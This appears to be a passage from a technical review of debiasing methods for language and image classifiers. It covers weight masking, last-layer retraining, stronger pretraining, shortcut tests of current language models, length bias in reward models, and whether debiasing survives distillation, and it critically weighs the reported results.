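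The DCT model still encodes much of the overlap information, since the overlap probe reached 85% accuracy on it. As with adversarial training, a linear probe can also miss information that a stronger classifier would recover.

### Debiasing by masking weights

If debiasing mainly changes how a model uses its features, an ordinary network may already contain the features needed for a robust answer. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested a method that relies on this possibility. They fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way, froze all its weights, and gave each weight in the main layers a trainable score. They trained the scores with a debiased focal loss and set every weight whose score was below a threshold to zero. Because the weights were frozen, the method could switch them off but not otherwise change them.

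The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column covers MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are entailed.

| Method | Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | Entailed, with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Masking with the ordinary loss | – | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 |
| Retraining | Small subset | 81.0 | 67.1 | 74.8 |
| Masking | Small subset | 81.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 |
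| Retraining | Small network | 83.0 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Masking | Small network | 82.2 | 67.9 | 74.0 |
| Masking | Hypothesis only | 82.9 | 64.3 | 79.0 |

Masking did as well on HANS as retraining the whole network. The best mask gained 6.7 points, and masking with the ordinary loss gained 2.2, so about a third of the best mask's gain doesn't depend on the debiased loss. On FEVER-Symmetric, masking raised or lowered accuracy by less than a point.

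All four methods with a small-subset or small-network model gained on HANS but lost 3 to 6 points in the last column, which covers pairs where negation misleads. This looks like bias switching on real data, but every pair in that column is entailed, so a model that answers "entailment" less often would show the same loss. Testing the same pairs with the negation removed, or a matching set of entailed pairs without negation, would help separate the two explanations.

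In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) took an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and used a product of experts to train a mask that removes some of its weights. The resulting subnetworks relied less on the bias than the full network, even with up to 70% of the weights removed, and did about as well as subnetworks taken from a debiased BERT. The researchers conclude that the biased network contains subnetworks that "already encode a less biased solution".

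This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because choosing which of 84 million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a BERT that had only been pretrained, they found subnetworks with up to half the weights removed that matched a fully fine-tuned, debiased BERT. The pretrained network had not been trained on the task, so the learning must have happened during the mask search. A successful mask therefore shows that a robust solution can be built from the network's weights, not that the network was already computing the relevant features.

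Another result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on biased data does build useful features, even while the model's answers follow the shortcut. Masks trained on the pretrained network learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy, especially on HANS, than masks trained after fine-tuning. About 55% of the usual fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

Subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT reached nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to the full network on MNLI when the mask training included out-of-distribution examples. This result is an upper limit for someone who already has data that breaks the shortcut. HANS uses only 30 templates, so the HANS score may also partly reflect learning those templates.

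Retraining only the last layer is a stricter test because it leaves far less room to learn something new. The image method NSF, described earlier, does little more than this and still greatly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. So, at least for that dataset, the features already contained most of the necessary information.

### When only some of the biases are known

A user with an incomplete list of biases should test each debiased model on cues that the method did not target. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites work in which mitigating one shortcut made models rely more on others. The most informative test pairs the targeted cue with another suspected cue and includes examples where both point to the correct label, where only one or the other does, and where neither does. The table shows invented results for a model that has switched from the targeted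 cue to the other one.

| Targeted cue | Other cue | Accuracy before debiasing | Accuracy after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 98% | 96% |
| Right | Wrong | 95% | 55% |
| Wrong | Right | 45% | 93% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30% | 50% |

Suppose a challenge set contains only examples where the targeted cue is wrong, and the other cue is right in 80% of them. Debiasing doubles the model's score on that set, from 42% to 84%. But on examples where the other cue is wrong, accuracy falls from 62.5% to 52.5% when the two rows are weighted equally. Whether debiasing has helped this user depends on which cue fails more often in the data the model will receive.

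It also helps to measure accuracy on examples without any of the known cues before debiasing. If an ordinary model is near chance there, it has probably not learned the task, and better training data or a different model is more likely to help than a new loss function. If it does well there but fails when a cue points the wrong way, as BERT did on Sum Numbers, it has learned something about the task that debiasing could make it rely on more.

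Noisy labels increase the risk that a debiased model switches to another bias. When Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or the product of experts relied more on the hidden bias, and models trained after deleting the biased examples relied on it even more. Models trained ordinarily or with confidence regularization relied more on the targeted bias. Correcting labels before debiasing may therefore help with biases the user has not listed.

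## Do stronger pretrained models make debiasing unnecessary?

Stronger pretrained models reduce the need for debiasing, but not for every shortcut. In two studies, RoBERTa without debiasing did better on HANS than a debiased BERT of about the same size, and in one of them debiasing RoBERTa added a few more points. In classifying toxic comments, however, RoBERTa relied on shortcuts at least as much as BERT did, and both needed debiasing.

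### A better model or more data

Liu and colleagues trained ten ordinary models on MNLI and tested them on the same challenge sets as their debiased BERT. They also tried adding training data. RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base, but its developers pretrained it for longer on more text. The large versions have about three times as many parameters as the base versions.

| Change | Main model | Training examples | HANS | SNLI hard | General average | MNLI |
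|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BERT-base | 393,000 | 63.8 | 72.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts, word overlap | BERT-base | 393,000 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Swapped pairs added | BERT-base | 785,000 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Paraphrases added | BERT-base | 785,000 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 57.7 | 83.7 |
| Larger model | BERT-large | 393,000 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 85.7 |
| Better pretraining | RoBERTa-base | 393,000 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 62.0 | 87.4 |
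| Both | RoBERTa-large | 393,000 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 66.1 | 89.9 |
| Four datasets merged | RoBERTa-base | 1,355,000 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 87.7 |
| Four datasets merged | RoBERTa-large | 1,355,000 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 67.2 | 90.4 |

Switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base gained 8.2 points on HANS, one point more than debiasing did. It also raised the other three scores by about 4 points each, while the product of experts lowered all three. The two models are the same size and were fine-tuned on the same data, but they were pretrained on different data. Pretraining matters a great deal on HANS, where three older networks without a pretrained language model scored between 50% and 54%, although one of them reached 77.3% on MNLI.

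Liu and colleagues augmented the training data with an altered copy of each example, doubling its size. Translating the hypothesis into German and back raised HANS accuracy by 2.7 points. Swapping premise and hypothesis, or replacing words in the hypothesis, changed it by at most 1.4 points in either direction. Swapping helped most on the challenge set of swapped sentences, where the score rose from 82.6% to 86.8%, but that set uses the same transformation. An ensemble of RoBERTa-large models also labeled many of the swapped pairs, so some of the gain may come from BERT learning from stronger models.

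Training on a merged set of four inference datasets (MNLI, SNLI, DNLI and ANLI) raised RoBERTa-base's HANS accuracy by 5 points. The similar gain on SNLI hard is less impressive, because the training data now includes SNLI and the test is no longer out-of-distribution. RoBERTa-large gained nothing on HANS from the extra data.

Longer training may also help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 passes through the data, instead of the usual 3, significantly improves its HANS accuracy. A debiased model that trains longer than its baseline therefore has an advantage unrelated to the bias-only model. This may have contributed to the large gains of He and colleagues, who gave BERT twice as many passes with their method.

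Ravuru and Srivastava's HANS results suggest the same. Their ordinary RoBERTa did better than their debiased BERT, and the product of experts added only 3.5 points to RoBERTa's score, compared with 11.4 to BERT's. RoBERTa also relied less on the shortcuts to begin with. Removing three patterns associated with contradiction from the input changed BERT's predictions but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's.

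The ordinary BERT in that study scored 11.4 points lower on HANS than the one in Liu and colleagues' study, so these comparisons hold only within each study.

### Retraining only the last layer

As the masking experiments suggested, an ordinary network may already contain useful features. It may simply give the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, therefore change only that layer:

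1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, and compute the network's feature vectors for them.
3. Fit a new last layer to these vectors with logistic regression.

In the balanced set, the shortcut doesn't predict the label, so using it does little to improve the new layer's predictions. The method needs no bias-only model and very little compute, but someone has to label the shortcut in every example of the balanced set. For Waterbirds, that means recording whether each background is land or water. This is less labelling than group DRO requires, but NSF and CHORD don't require any shortcut labels.

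To find out whether the features exist, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them again with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images where the background matches the bird | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

All three networks recognize the birds about equally well when there is no background to mislead them. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so some of the features they use to recognize birds may come from pretraining.

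Small networks trained on artificial images gave similar results, with one exception. The top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1, which is the shortcut, and the bottom half shows the object to classify. When the shortcut was right in every training image, the networks classified 0% of the worst group correctly. Logistic regression on their features still separated sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. If the shortcut is perfectly reliable and much simpler than the task, ordinary training may not produce the features that a new last layer would need.

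Ravuru and Srivastava compared last-layer retraining with a product of experts, using the same network, training data and list of shortcut patterns for both. They formed the groups from these patterns, so they needed no human group labels. The table shows accuracy on the worst of 16 groups in CivilComments, each combining a toxicity label with one of eight identities.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
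|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 67.0 | 71.8 |

The ranking reverses on HANS, where retraining only the last layer brought no clear gain. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct the syntactic patterns in language inference, which are spread across three labels. Retraining BERT's last layer also lowered its MNLI score by 3.4 points.

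On CivilComments, the ordinary RoBERTa scored 3.3 points lower than the ordinary BERT, so better pretraining did not weaken the association between identity terms and toxicity. Last-layer retraining gained 12.9 points with BERT and 16.5 with RoBERTa. But its lead over the product of experts depends on the list of patterns. When the list held the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, BERT reached 69.3% with the product of experts and 64.8% with last-layer retraining, which varied by almost 7 points between runs.

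### Shortcut tests of current language models

Many users now prompt a large language model instead of fine-tuning a classifier. They don't train anything, so they can't debias with a bias-only model. But the language model may have learned the same shortcuts from other data.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on MNLI and ANLI. They removed words that a human reader would need, such as all the nouns, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. With three labels, chance accuracy is one third, so a model that drops from 90% to 70% keeps 65% of its above-chance accuracy.

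With nouns removed, the seven models that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues in the hypothesis. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Size made little difference. Two OLMo 3 models with the same training data, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but that result comes from only 400 examples per task.

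A model might also do well on damaged MNLI pairs because its training data included the originals. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the range across models.

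| Measure | 168 pairs in MNLI's style | 148 pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words like "not" and "never", every model tested this way kept less of its accuracy on those pairs. Current language models can therefore use hypothesis cues, and memorization can't explain this.

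Although the models used the cues when the nouns were missing, they still got at least 93% right on intact pairs without the cues, which suggests they don't depend on the cues when the nouns are present. Results on the original MNLI provide similar evidence. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and 87.4% on the others, a gap of 6 points. The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018 had a gap of more than 23 points on a similar split. The two models differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement.

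The new pairs are easy, and most had only one annotator. They don't test word overlap, a cue that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say some of the models may use. They also include no set in which the cue points to the wrong label, which would be the most direct test of whether a model depends on it.

Fine-tuning a large model on MNLI exposes it to the same shortcuts as BERT. HANS can still be used to test the fine-tuned model. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, uses it to test Llama-2-7B. Training a model of that size with and without a bias-only model would show whether debiasing still helps.

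### Length bias in reward models

Researchers have already tried this with reward models, which are classifiers that predict which answers people prefer. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, then train a chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people more often prefer the longer answer, the reward model can learn to reward length.

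Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to counter this. Their main models have 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only model has 560 million. The bias-only model receives the same text with random noise added to its word vectors, which is meant to hide the meaning but leave the length visible. The two models train together, and only the main model scores answers after training.

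A product of experts for pairs usually adds the two models' score differences. Suppose the bias-only model scores the longer answer 2 points higher and the untrained main model scores both the same. The combined probability for the longer answer is 0.88. If people preferred the longer answer, the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 without the bias-only model, so the main model learns little from the pair. If they preferred the shorter answer, the loss is 2.13.

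The table compares reward models with and without the product of experts, using the same main model and preference data. The correlation is between an answer's length and its reward.

| Main model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, product of experts | Change in the chat model's answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | −1% |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | −4% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | −15% |

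The method weakened the link between length and reward in all three cases, though only slightly for LLaMA. With Alpaca, human judges preferred the new chat model's answers to the ordinary model's in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but Shen and colleagues used a limited number of samples.

They also report higher reward scores, but their results on the main dataset don't consistently support this. With LLaMA, the new chat model had a lower average score than the ordinary chat model on all five reward models used for evaluation. Some of those reward models may score long answers higher, so the lower scores don't prove that the answers got worse.

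It is also unclear whether the bias-only model captured only length. In a test with BLOOMZ, it picked the preferred answer in about 67% of pairs, almost as often as the main model. Unless length explains nearly everything the main model can predict, the bias-only model had also learned a good deal about quality.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) avoids this problem by using a lightweight model that fits the reward as a function of length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a regularization term instead. With a stronger term, the reward model ranks shorter answers higher, which the paper takes as a sign of reduced bias. But a reward model that had become biased towards short answers would show the same change.

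### Does debiasing survive distillation?

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often distil them, as teachers, into smaller models called students. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether a debiased teacher passes on its robustness. They used language models (BERT and T5) and image models (ResNet and ViT), with five sizes of each. They compared ordinary training with eight debiasing methods on MNLI, Quora Question Pairs, Waterbirds and CelebA, using three random seeds. All the models are far smaller than current large language models.

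The table shows average differences in points. Out-of-distribution performance means the score on HANS or PAWS for text and worst-group accuracy for images.

| Distillation | Teacher and student, in-distribution | Teacher and student, OOD | Student with and without distillation, in-distribution | Student with and without distillation, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
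| With augmented or balanced data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Through models of intermediate size | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Students do worse than their teachers, especially out of distribution, and Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that distillation undermines debiasing. But the students are also smaller, and most of the 7.3-point out-of-distribution loss seems to come from that. In the last two columns, which hold the student's size fixed, distillation improved in-distribution performance slightly compared with debiasing the small model directly, and changed out-of-distribution performance by only 0.7 points.

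The paper also reports that the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance differs by 12.7 points between teacher and student. But average losses of 5.1 and 7.3 points would widen the gap by only 2.2 points, so the separate scores are easier to interpret.

A larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. With ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students learned best from teachers close to their own size, so Cheng and colleagues tried distilling in steps. Better data helped more than either of the other two changes, although it also changed the teacher's training data.
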